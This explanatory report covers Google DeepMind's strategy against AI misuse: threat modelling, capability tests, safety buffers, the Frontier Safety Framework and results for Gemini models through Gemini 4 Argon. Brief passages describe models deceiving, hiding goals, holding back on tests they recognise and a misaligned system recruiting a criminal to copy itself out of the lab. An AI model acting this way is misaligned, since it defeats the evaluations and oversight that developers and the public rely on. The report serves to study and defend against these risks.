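# How Google DeepMind's AGI safety approach guards against misuse

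## What misuse is and how the strategy is put together

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory and develops the Gemini models. In April 2025 it published a paper on how to keep very capable AI systems from causing severe harm. One of the paper's two main subjects is misuse, the deliberate use of such a system to do damage. To guard against misuse, the company tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm and adds demanding safeguards only if the model could.

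### The 2025 paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The blog post that announced the paper, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The paper uses a higher standard, a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its thirty authors, who include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, think such systems could plausibly arrive by 2030.

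Google DeepMind defines severe harm as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. It does not set an exact threshold, which it believes society should decide rather than the company. A fatal self-driving car crash falls below the threshold, because human drivers regularly cause such crashes, while the permanent destruction of humanity is far above it.

For most technologies, Shah and colleagues favour releasing in stages, watching for problems and fixing them as they appear. That method fails when even the first incident would be intolerable, so severe harms call for early precautions. But early precautions rest on thin evidence, and some will turn out to be useless or disproportionate. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They respond by preparing for dangers whose underlying capabilities they can already foresee, and putting off the more speculative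 ones until there is more evidence.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes its strategy as a research agenda and "a roadmap rather than a solution". The safeguards it lists are therefore ones that Google DeepMind considers worth developing, and some of them did not work well in 2025. The paper favours techniques that fit into the way companies already train models, because Google DeepMind wanted safeguards it could put in place at short notice.

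The test-first approach depends on capabilities growing without large sudden jumps, because a test gives useful warning only if the next model is not wildly more capable than the last one. Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to grow this way as long as the computing power and research effort behind them also grow gradually.

### What counts as misuse

The paper defines misuse as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer. The standard example is a hacker who gets a model to help attack critical infrastructure. "Using" a model includes asking it questions, modifying it and deploying it. Harm that the developer wanted would fall outside the definition.

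Shah and colleagues set misuse beside three other kinds of risk:

- **Misalignment:** the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving a convincing answer that it has the information to recognise as false.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing it, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it had no record that the line needed maintenance.
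- **Structural risks:** harm comes out of the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, and no change to any single one of them would have prevented it.

Google DeepMind groups risks by what a developer has to do to address them, so it treats misuse and misalignment separately even though a malicious human and a misaligned machine may cause the same disaster. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering already handles them fairly well, and structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a single company can't supply. Real cases can belong to more than one group. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the laboratory, and Google DeepMind would then apply the defences against both misuse and misalignment.

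### Why AI could weaken existing deterrents

Societies already stop most people who want to do great damage. Police and intelligence services intercept some attacks, and the prospect of prison deters many others. Shah and colleagues give four reasons why highly capable AI could weaken these protections.

A capable model would give its user weapons expertise and the equivalent of a large workforce. More people would be able to carry out a devastating attack, and the incentive to attempt one would also grow. How much this raises the risk depends on the offence-defence balance, with the largest increase where AI helps attackers substantially more than defenders.

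AI could also make attackers harder to catch by helping them evade surveillance. Google DeepMind is less sure of this risk, since AI may help investigators see through the evasion too, which makes it the weakest of the four reasons for concern.

AI may disrupt existing defences because it is developing quickly, while laws, norms and monitoring systems adapt slowly. There may be a period when the old protections no longer fit and the new ones do not yet exist. If so, a safeguard that will eventually fail can still be worth having, provided it holds long enough for the rest of society to catch up.

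The last reason is automation at scale. A large crime usually takes accomplices, who can refuse or alert the authorities. Someone who can hand the work to AI systems needs fewer of them. One person may also be able to do more damage. A single attacker can use a car as a weapon today, and in the future might direct a fleet of cars.

When the paper appeared, most publicly known misuse involved manipulating information, such as deepfakes that flattered a political candidate or scam calls that imitated a real person's voice, though state-affiliated groups had reportedly already used generative AI in cyber operations. The paper focuses on the further harms that more capable systems might make possible, and it names several domains.

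In cybersecurity, defence is difficult and public information about attacks is plentiful. Future models could find unknown software flaws faster, or carry out attacks without a human operator. In biology, a model could make dangerous agents more potent or make them easier for amateurs to use. The paper treats chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as less worrying than biological ones, because biological attacks can spread by contagion, strongly favour the attacker and have a relatively low barrier to entry. It adds that the size of AI's contribution remains very uncertain. The paper includes persuasion because AI could make political manipulation cheaper or more effective, and could hold tailored conversations with many people at once without tiring. It also includes AI research, because help with building more powerful AI could bring all the other dangers closer.

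### Weights, training and access

A model such as Gemini is a neural network. Its **weights** are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Developers begin with **pre-training**, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. The model gains most of its knowledge at this stage, including knowledge that could be dangerous. In **post-training**, developers then shape the model's behaviour so that it follows instructions, gives useful answers and declines certain requests. **Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers fine-tune as part of post-training, and customers may do it to adapt a model to their own work.

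Most customers have no access to the model's weights. They use the model through an **API** (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on the developer's computers, and customers receive only its answers. The developer can therefore inspect a request, withhold an answer or close an account.

A thief who copies the weights escapes all of these controls. The thief may also be able to remove the refusals trained into the model, since Shah and colleagues note that fine-tuning alone can often strip out a model's safeguards. Most of the other protections therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

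### How the safeguards fit together

Shah and colleagues summarise the strategy in a diagram that begins and ends with a test. The first test is the dangerous capability evaluation, which measures whether a model can do tasks that stand in for the ones an attacker would need. The result shows whether safeguards are necessary. The capability threshold is the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm. If the model stays below that threshold, the developer can argue that it is safe because it is not capable enough to be dangerous.

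If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies three kinds of safeguards. During training, the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or tries to suppress the dangerous capability altogether. During deployment, the developer monitors use for signs of misuse and may restrict the most powerful capabilities to vetted users. Security measures protect the model's weights from theft.

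The last step is red teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards. How far they get is evidence of whether the safeguards suffice. As in the first test, the developer tries to misuse its own model without doing actual harm, but this time with all the safeguards in place instead of none. The red-teaming results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

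The strategy also includes societal readiness, a defence that does not depend on the model's safeguards holding. It means using AI to strengthen the outside world, for example by quickly patching flaws in critical infrastructure, so that an attack is still difficult for someone who gets past the safeguards.

Google DeepMind's approach does not apply every safeguard to every model, because strong safeguards can block beneficial uses and slow down development. For example, deleting a model's dual-use knowledge for everyone could make the model useless to legitimate researchers. Testing first is meant to ensure that developers add strong safeguards when the risk justifies them.

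This economy makes the strategy depend heavily on the first test. If the test misses a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind won't apply the heightened safeguards. However, it continues to apply some protections to models below the thresholds as part of ordinary development, according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

In April 2025 the test-first rule still required little of the company. Shah and colleagues cited early evidence that existing models did not meaningfully add to anyone's ability to cause severe harm. That judgement is now dated, because the safety assessment of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest frontier model, could not rule out that it had reached various thresholds, as the AI commentator Zvi reported in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google withheld the model from the general public when it announced it, according to Digital Journal's *Google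 restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Google DeepMind does not expect any one safeguard to hold by itself, so it relies on **defence in depth**, the use of several layers so that one can catch what another misses. The company's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* illustrates the idea with stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but the holes seldom line up.

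How much the layers add depends on whether they miss different attacks. Suppose three filters each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through, and the second and third filters add nothing. Shah and colleagues claim only that techniques for detecting misuse have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", and they acknowledge that the research they drew on had not measured the benefit of combining them. The realistic aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive. Google DeepMind (2025) stated the same goal for a related problem, instructions hidden in material that a model reads, noting that no model is completely immune.

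The strategy is also limited because it works by controlling access, which assumes that dangerous capabilities appear in large models built by a few developers. If someone could assemble the same capability from parts that are easy to reproduce, safeguards on any one part would achieve little. Google DeepMind accepts this, and also accepts that an attacker who meets strong safeguards at one company can switch to a less careful competitor.

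### The Frontier Safety Framework

The paper explains which safeguards Google DeepMind has in mind and why. A separate document, the Frontier Safety Framework (the Framework), sets out the procedure for deciding when a particular model needs them. Shah and colleagues describe the Framework as the way the company puts its misuse strategy into practice. The current edition, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), briefly lists possible safeguards against misuse and refers readers to the paper's misuse chapter in a footnote.

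The Framework is the older of the two. Google DeepMind lists four versions:

- **Version 1.0 (May 17, 2024)** covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in an archive of AI governance documents.
- **Version 2.0 (February 4, 2025)** was the edition in force when the paper came out two months later. It dealt with misuse and with deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system hides goals its developer did not intend.
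- **Version 3.0 (September 22, 2025)** added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It also extended the company's safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models.
- **Version 3.1 (April 17, 2026)** introduced a lower tier of warning levels and raised the recommended security for models that reach a misuse threshold.

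The Framework calls a capability threshold in a given risk domain a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Version 3.1 added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), at which a model may pose a risk of significant but not severe harm. The current edition has CCLs for misuse in three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The paper listed AI research as an example of misuse risk, but the Framework now puts it in the same domain as misalignment.

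Version 3.1 of the Framework was still the newest edition on September 23, 2026, as Rijo noted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* (2026). Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt a document of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve while version 3.0 was current. These documents are mostly voluntary commitments, and the company that writes the rules usually also runs the tests and judges the results. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the latest edition an improvement but found its new governance section thin and objected that the Framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

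## How threat models and capability tests decide when safeguards are needed

Strong safeguards can block good uses of a model and slow its development, so Google DeepMind wants to add the heaviest ones only when the risk justifies these drawbacks. It uses threat models and capability tests to decide when that is.

### The case for testing first

Shah and colleagues note that if safety were the only goal, a company could easily avoid every harm from AGI by never building it. They think the benefits in fields such as medicine and education are too large to give up, and they ask for a careful weighing of the advantages and drawbacks of any safeguard that would limit those benefits. This view supports testing a model's capabilities before deciding on safeguards. If a model can't help anyone cause severe harm, heavy safeguards against such harm burden its users without protecting anyone.

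A capability test can miss a dangerous capability, which is much worse than a false alarm. The company may then release that capability to the public without heightened protection, whereas a false alarm means that it spends money on unnecessary safeguards and some users lose a useful answer.

Shah and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the risk that tests underestimate a model. Testers should try to bring out the model's full ability before scoring it, a process called elicitation. Developers should also leave a safety buffer, so that a test result prompts action while the model is still some way below the dangerous level. Both measures make the tests more cautious, but neither helps if the company never thought to test for a capability. Gradual release partly addresses this gap, because a model's many users are likely to discover abilities that the company overlooked. It works better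 for ordinary harms than for severe ones, where the user who makes the discovery could be an attacker.

### From threat model to threshold

Well before anyone tests a model, researchers use threat modelling, a practice borrowed from cybersecurity, to work out how someone could plausibly use it to cause severe harm. They ask who the attackers might be, what they want, what the model would let them do and how much damage would follow. A lone amateur and a well-funded criminal group lack different things, so the same model could help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

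Threat modeling produces realistic descriptions of the most plausible routes to harm, with estimates of the expected damage. Google DeepMind uses these to work out which capabilities would most increase the risk, which safeguards would help most and how robust those safeguards have to be.

The researchers can then choose a capability threshold. Shah and colleagues compare the model's help with that of existing tools, so a model that only repeated what an attacker could easily find with a search engine would stay below the threshold. They also want each threshold to mark the point at which a developer needs further safeguards to keep or release the model safely.

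Shah and colleagues think developers can set sensible thresholds for current and near-future models, but can't foresee which safeguards will suit models far beyond those. Society's defences also change as AI improves. Developers will therefore have to reassess the thresholds regularly and revise the safeguards to match.

### Four kinds of test

A threshold describes an effect in the world, such as an amateur's improved chance of building a weapon. Testers can't measure that effect directly, so they use proxy tasks and decide which score corresponds to the threshold. Shah and colleagues describe four formats for dangerous capability evaluations.

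Software can mark a model's answers to a multiple-choice test, so testers can easily repeat the test on every new model. The format makes sense when the danger depends mostly on the knowledge the model can pass on, such as instructions for a harmful technical procedure. But recognising a correct answer is easier than guiding someone through the work, so a high score may overstate the practical danger.

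Open-ended questions produce answers closer to what a real user would see. The model answers in its own words and a human expert grades the result, which can show whether an explanation is complete enough to follow. Expert grading is slower, and experts may disagree about the same answer.

For an agent task, testers have the model do the work itself. They give it scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and assign it activities that an attacker would have to carry out. Testers can also define milestones to measure how far a model got before it failed. Shah and colleagues prefer this gradual measurement to a simple pass or fail. If one model completes two steps of ten and its successor completes six, the developer can see that its models are approaching the threshold.

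The last format is the human uplift trial, in which participants attempt a difficult or dangerous task with a model's help and researchers measure how much they achieve. This is the most direct way to measure uplift, the gain from using the model rather than existing tools. Shah and colleagues recommend it when the other formats leave it unclear how much a model would help different kinds of attacker. For example, a model that answers every exam question correctly might still fail to identify where a beginner is going wrong.

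### Bringing out a model's full ability

A low score on a capability test is evidence of safety only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Shah and colleagues want the score to reflect what a motivated attacker could get out of the model with a comparable amount of extra work, such as writing better prompts, fine-tuning the model or using more computing power for each answer.

Testers should measure a model's abilities without safeguards limiting them, partly because someone who steals the weights can easily remove the safeguards. If testers leave safeguards on, they may mistake a refusal for an inability.

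New techniques can also make a model more capable after its release, even for people who have no access to its weights. Shah and colleagues cite the security researchers Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. A developer relying on the original score would have badly underestimated the model.

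A model may also fail a test that it has the ability to pass. Shah and colleagues note that someone could have adjusted the model to do badly, and active elicitation helps to rule this out. The model could also recognise the test and hold back. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this problem separately in its assessment of weapons risks. According to Zvi, Argon is much more aware than earlier models that it is being tested, though how far this affects the results is unclear.

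Testers can always find another way to improve a score, so Shah and colleagues leave open how much elicitation is enough. They think it would probably be too cautious, and a poor use of safety researchers' time, for a developer to put in more effort than any attacker would.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), testers try to give the model suitable scaffolding and computing power, so that the score also reflects what it can do in the systems people will build around it. The company accepts that outsiders may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it does, so it concludes that its tests must be conservative. One way to achieve this without testing indefinitely is to lower the score that triggers an alert.

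### Why a score does not settle the matter

Even after thorough elicitation, it can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Shah and colleagues acknowledge three difficulties: thresholds are often abstract, testers can't always run a dangerous task from beginning to end, and developers can't test continuously.

The thresholds are abstract, which makes them hard to turn into tests. Suppose the threshold is a meaningful increase in an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a biological weapon. The testers have to decide how large an increase is meaningful and which weapons count, and a benchmark can't answer those questions for them. Shah and colleagues say that answering them takes an enormous amount of threat modelling, and two careful teams could well reach different answers.

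Ethics and cost rule out testing many threats in full. Google DeepMind can't ask an amateur to try building a biological weapon with AI, but it can test whether the model helps someone pass an exam about part of the process. The result could overstate the danger, because an attacker also needs materials and practical skill, or understate it, because the model may help in ways the exam doesn't cover.

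The third difficulty is that a model can improve between two tests. A developer who discovers the danger only when the model has reached the threshold may have no safeguards ready. Developers therefore set an alert below the threshold and treat the distance between the two as a safety buffer.

### How large the buffer has to be

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a score of 80 marks the threshold and scores rise by 5 points a month. The company tests every two months and needs four months to build its safeguards. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alert score in one test, and the company doesn't learn that it has passed that score until the next test, two months later. Building the safeguards takes another four months. The score rises by 30 points over those six months, so the alert score has to be 50.

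Suppose the testers fail to draw out the models' full abilities, and every model scores 10 points too low. A model that should score 50 then scores 40, so the company has to lower its alert threshold to 40.

| Assumption | Buffer needed | Alert score |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise 5 points a month | 5 × (2 + 4) = 30 | 50 |
| The same, but tests read 10 points too low | 30 + 10 = 40 | 40 |
| Scores rise 10 points a month | 10 × (2 + 4) = 60 | 20 |
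| Scores rise 10 points a month and tests read 10 points too low | 60 + 10 = 70 | 10 |

If progress is faster than the company assumed, the buffer runs out early. Suppose scores rise by 10 points a month, the alert is still at 50 and elicitation is perfect. A model just under 50 in one test scores about 70 in the next and reaches 80 a month later, three months before the safeguards are ready. Even if the company tested often enough to notice the moment the score hit 50, it would have only three months to do four months' work. It would have to build safeguards faster, start earlier or delay the release.

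Progress also doesn't follow a straight line. Shah and colleagues note that the less predictable it is, the wider the safety margins have to be, until protection takes too many resources to be practical. Their approach can tolerate sudden improvements that are fairly small, rare and limited to a narrow skill. A jump in one skill is less worrying because severe harm usually requires a complex plan, which may still fail because of the model's other weaknesses. An emergency effort can deal with an occasional surprise, but they consider it too resource-intensive to rely on as a general strategy.

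In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines a model's size, training data, computing power and algorithmic improvements into a single measure. To leave a buffer, the company planned to design tests that a model would pass before it came within one of these intervals of the dangerous level.

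A buffer of that size covers the gap between two tests but, in the worst case, leaves no time to build safeguards. The company's fallback was to pause development or deployment, or to add further measures such as more precise tests.

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind no longer gives a fixed interval for testing and instead ties it to changes in the model. It fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. After later rounds of post-training, it checks whether the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier reasons for judging the risk acceptable, and repeats the full assessment if so. This check relies largely on general benchmarks, which might not reveal a gain in one narrow and dangerous skill, though the company may add shortened versions of its dangerous capability tests.

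If progress outpaces the buffer, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds. It may also update an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. This can be reasonable, since a model may cross the threshold on an easy test long before it poses any real danger. But it also lets the company reset the threshold based on its own judgement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) suggested adding further capability assessments in this situation.

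### The misuse thresholds in version 3.1

To set a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google DeepMind traces the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. It defines the three misuse CCLs as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN):** the model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in the company's reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale.
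- **Cyber attacks:** the model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, with the same result. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory because research on it is at an early stage.

Expected harm is the damage an event would cause, weighted by the event's likelihood. A model could therefore reach a critical capability level (CCL) either by making a rare catastrophe somewhat more likely or by making a likely attack much worse. Google DeepMind measures the increase in expected harm against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach a CCL even if competitors already sell equally capable models.

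Earlier definitions were more concrete. Under version 2.0, adopted in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), a model reached one of the cyber levels if it cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Another level covered models that could drastically reduce the cost of attacks on poorly defended organisations. Version 3.0 replaced both with the current test of expected harm. Flynn and colleagues explained that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. The new test is closer to what people care about, but a rise in expected harm is harder to check than a tenfold reduction in cost or resources.

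The company introduced the lower Tracked Capability Level (TCL) to spot less extreme risks sooner. So far, the only misuse domain with a TCL is CBRN, which leaves cyber attacks and manipulation without one. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives the same kinds of people enough uplift to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm.

A model at a TCL could already contribute to real damage, though on a smaller scale than a model at a CCL. Reaching an alert threshold instead means that a model may soon reach a CCL, even if it is harmless for now.

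### What each level triggers

The Framework links each result to a different response.

| Result of the assessment | Google DeepMind's response |
|---|---|
| No TCL or CCL reached | It treats the risk as acceptable for further development and release. |
| Alert threshold for a CCL crossed | It examines how close the model is to the CCL, analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. |
| Misuse TCL reached | It applies safeguards in proportion to the risk, assesses what risk remains and reviews that assessment before external release. |
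| Misuse CCL reached | It does the same, adds a safety case and recommends a minimum level of security for the model's weights. |

For a model that has reached a TCL or CCL, the decision depends on residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It also considers what other companies offer, and may conclude that its own release adds little risk if a comparable model is already public with weaker safeguards.

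That comparison makes some sense, since attackers can switch models, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else. If several companies reason this way, each can cite the others' releases to justify its own while the total risk grows.

The requirement for misuse safeguards applies to releases outside the company. Google DeepMind considers its existing background checks and access restrictions sufficient to address misuse by its own staff. It may let a small number of trusted testers use a model without a full capability assessment if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the relevant government authorities.

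### Who makes the decision

Google DeepMind can release a model at a TCL or CCL externally only after the Framework's "appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk. Version 3.1 of the Framework does not identify this body, but it mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating difficult decisions.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind listed its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples of internal bodies that would approve a response plan. It also wrote that a plan might put deployment or further development on hold if adequate safeguards were not available. Version 3.1 omits the councils' names and the explicit mention of a hold, although the company can still block an external release by refusing to accept the risk.

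A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, criticised this vagueness in a personal capacity. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the reviewer objected that readers can't tell who can stop a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The reviewer also wanted a clearer line between significant and severe CBRN harm, because only that distinction separates the TCL from the CCL. Without a clearer line, the same test results could support either classification, and only a CCL requires a safety case.

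Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk is still developing. Abstract thresholds and indirect tests make some judgement unavoidable. But the company also has a commercial interest in releasing the model, which is a good reason to let outsiders check its judgement.

Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind involves external experts "as needed", and the reviewer complained that the company doesn't specify when it would involve them, what they would do or what information they would receive. Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. Google DeepMind does use outside testers, and its Argon report has a section on independent safety testing for CBRN risks, but the Framework lets the company decide how much weight to give their findings.

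## What the capability tests have found in Gemini models

Shah and colleagues judged in April 2025 that existing models did not meaningfully help anyone cause severe harm. By October 2026, Google DeepMind was less confident. Its tests of Gemini 4 Argon did not settle whether the model was nearing the critical levels for cyber attacks and biological weapons.

### From Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro

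In early 2025, Google DeepMind researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 cyber challenges covering the stages of an attack, from gathering intelligence on a target to developing malware. They avoided public exercises that the model might have seen in training. The model solved two trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that it lacked the skills for real operations.

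The model solved 12 of the 50 challenges (24%) but succeeded in only 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%), so it often failed at challenges it could sometimes solve. The higher figure matters more for a threat assessment because an attacker can usually try again.

The Gemini 2.5 models were the first to cross alert thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the one for cyber attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which uses more computing power on each answer, crossed the one for CBRN weapons. Gemini 3 Pro also crossed the cyber threshold. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company documents, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro did too.

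None of these models reached a CCL. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in July 2026 that this was still the case (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026).

| Model | Date | Domain | Result | Response under the Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | Early 2025 | Cyber | 12 of 50 challenges solved | None needed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April to June 2025 | Cyber | Alert threshold crossed, CCL not reached | Response plan |
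| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | CBRN | Alert threshold crossed, CCL not reached | Response plan |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Cyber | Alert threshold crossed, CCL not reached | Response plan |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Cyber | Alert threshold crossed, CCL not reached | Response plan |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | Cyber and biological | Google "cannot rule out" that the model is approaching the CCLs | New safeguards and a restricted launch |

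On this record, the safety buffer worked as intended. More than a year passed between the first alert in each domain and the doubts about Argon, which gave the company time to prepare safeguards. But an alert that stays on for a year gives little information about how much closer each new model has come to a critical capability level, so the company needs harder tests to measure that.

Google DeepMind also needs to run its capability tests often. *Model cards*, its list of published model summaries, dates the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash to May 19, 2026, and those for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to July 21, August 13 and September 2. The last two gaps were about three weeks each, which leaves little time for an expert-graded test and none for a long trial with human participants. Much therefore depends on the Framework's quicker check of whether a model has improved enough to need a full assessment.

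### What Google found in Gemini 4 Argon

The executive summary of Argon's safety report, as quoted by Zvi, names two misuse levels that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching": the CCL for cyber attacks and the CBRN level, where the concern is biological information.

"Unmitigated" means the finding describes the model without its safeguards, as someone who stole its weights might use it. "Approaching" means Google has not announced that Argon has reached either threshold.

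#### The cyber assessment

To build its cyber threat model, Google studied several high-impact attacks and worked with specialists to estimate the cost of every step, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. They then considered how far foreseeable advances in AI could lower each cost.

A model would have to help with nearly every part of an attack to reach the tenfold cost reduction that version 2.0 of the Framework used as a threshold. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attack costs $100,000 and half of that is spent on finding a software flaw and preparing to exploit it. A model that makes this half 90% cheaper saves $45,000, and the attack still costs $55,000. Even a model that did this half for free would only halve the total.

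Argon's results on ordinary security work are consistent with the concern. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports Google's claim that the model can find, confirm and patch critical flaws without human help. Argon scored 68% on a benchmark for fixing vulnerabilities, which tied it for first place. In a test by the security company Wiz that involved probing live web systems without seeing their source code, Argon did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber at mapping the points open to attack, finding flaws and showing that they were exploitable. Google also says Argon found a critical flaw in hospital software that earlier frontier models had missed.

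Most of these tests are Google's own, and a company announcing a product has reason to pick flattering ones. They also measure parts of an attack rather than how much a model lowers its total cost. Still, finding a security flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, so strong defensive results are some evidence of offensive ability.

Argon's full capabilities are also harder to elicit than those of its predecessors. Google raised the limit on a single response from 64,000 to 1 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Help Net Security reported that this lets the model think and write for hundreds of thousands of tokens in one run. A test that stops the model after a short attempt could therefore miss capabilities that a patient attacker would find. Google DeepMind's cyber assessment has one section on elicitation and another on independent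 external testing.

#### The biological assessment

In the CBRN chapter, Google DeepMind starts with threat modelling, then assesses the CCL and the lower Tracked Capability Level (TCL) separately. It follows these with "static evaluations" (fixed sets of questions), external testing and a check for deliberate underperformance.

Fixed question sets have lost much of their value as evidence about biological risk. Models now score close to the maximum on most public multiple-choice benchmarks in this area, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on these benchmarks, but they now clearly beat them. When every new model gets nearly everything right, the scores can't be used to tell which is more dangerous. A low score could still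 support a claim that a model lacks a capability, but frontier models no longer score low.

### What "cannot rule out" commits Google to

A finding of "cannot rule out" falls between crossing an alert threshold and reaching a CCL. Google must prepare a response plan if it treats Argon as close to the CCL, and must also write a safety case before an external release if it treats Argon as having reached it.

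Google has acted much as if Argon might have reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It added safeguards, tested them in the cyber and CBRN domains, and launched the model first to a restricted group. This fits King's statement to Axios in July that the company would not launch a model at a CCL without appropriate mitigations.

The finding also changes the argument for releasing the model. For earlier models, Google could make an inability safety case, an argument that the model is too weak to enable the harm. When test results are too uncertain to show this, the company needs safeguards and a mitigation-based safety case, an argument that those safeguards will work.

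However, the phrase leaves Google considerable discretion. Google does not have to find out whether Argon is actually above the threshold, and outsiders get no score that would have settled the matter. Zvi sees an industry-wide trend towards "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall view. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. The major laboratories' decisions have seemed reasonable to him so far, but he complains that none of the laboratories will make firm commitments.

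### Whether high scores mean real uplift

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These results alone might suggest that a beginner with a chatbot would do well in a laboratory.

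In a randomised trial reported in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

The trial is the best available evidence that benchmark scores overstate practical danger. A beginner may not know to ask the questions a model can answer correctly, and can't get manual skill, or the experience to notice that a culture looks wrong, from written answers.

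But it can't show that the uplift was zero, because so few people finished. If the groups were nearly equal in size, the percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with a language model to about 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would nearly double the success rate, which could matter a great deal where one success might cause mass casualties. Participants with language models also did somewhat better on most individual tasks, although the differences were not statistically significant.

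The trial used models from mid-2025, the generation of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not think those models had reached the CBRN threshold, so the result is consistent with its assessment at the time, but it can't show whether Argon has reached the threshold. The trial also tested only novices, while the threshold covers attackers with low to medium resources, some of whom may have training that lets them make better use of a model's advice.

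Testing planning costs less than testing laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model materially improves a non-expert's ability to plan a high-consequence attack, compared with public tools alone. This test is closer to the Framework's idea of uplift than an exam is, because it compares people with and without the model, but it leaves out the practical stage, where most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed.

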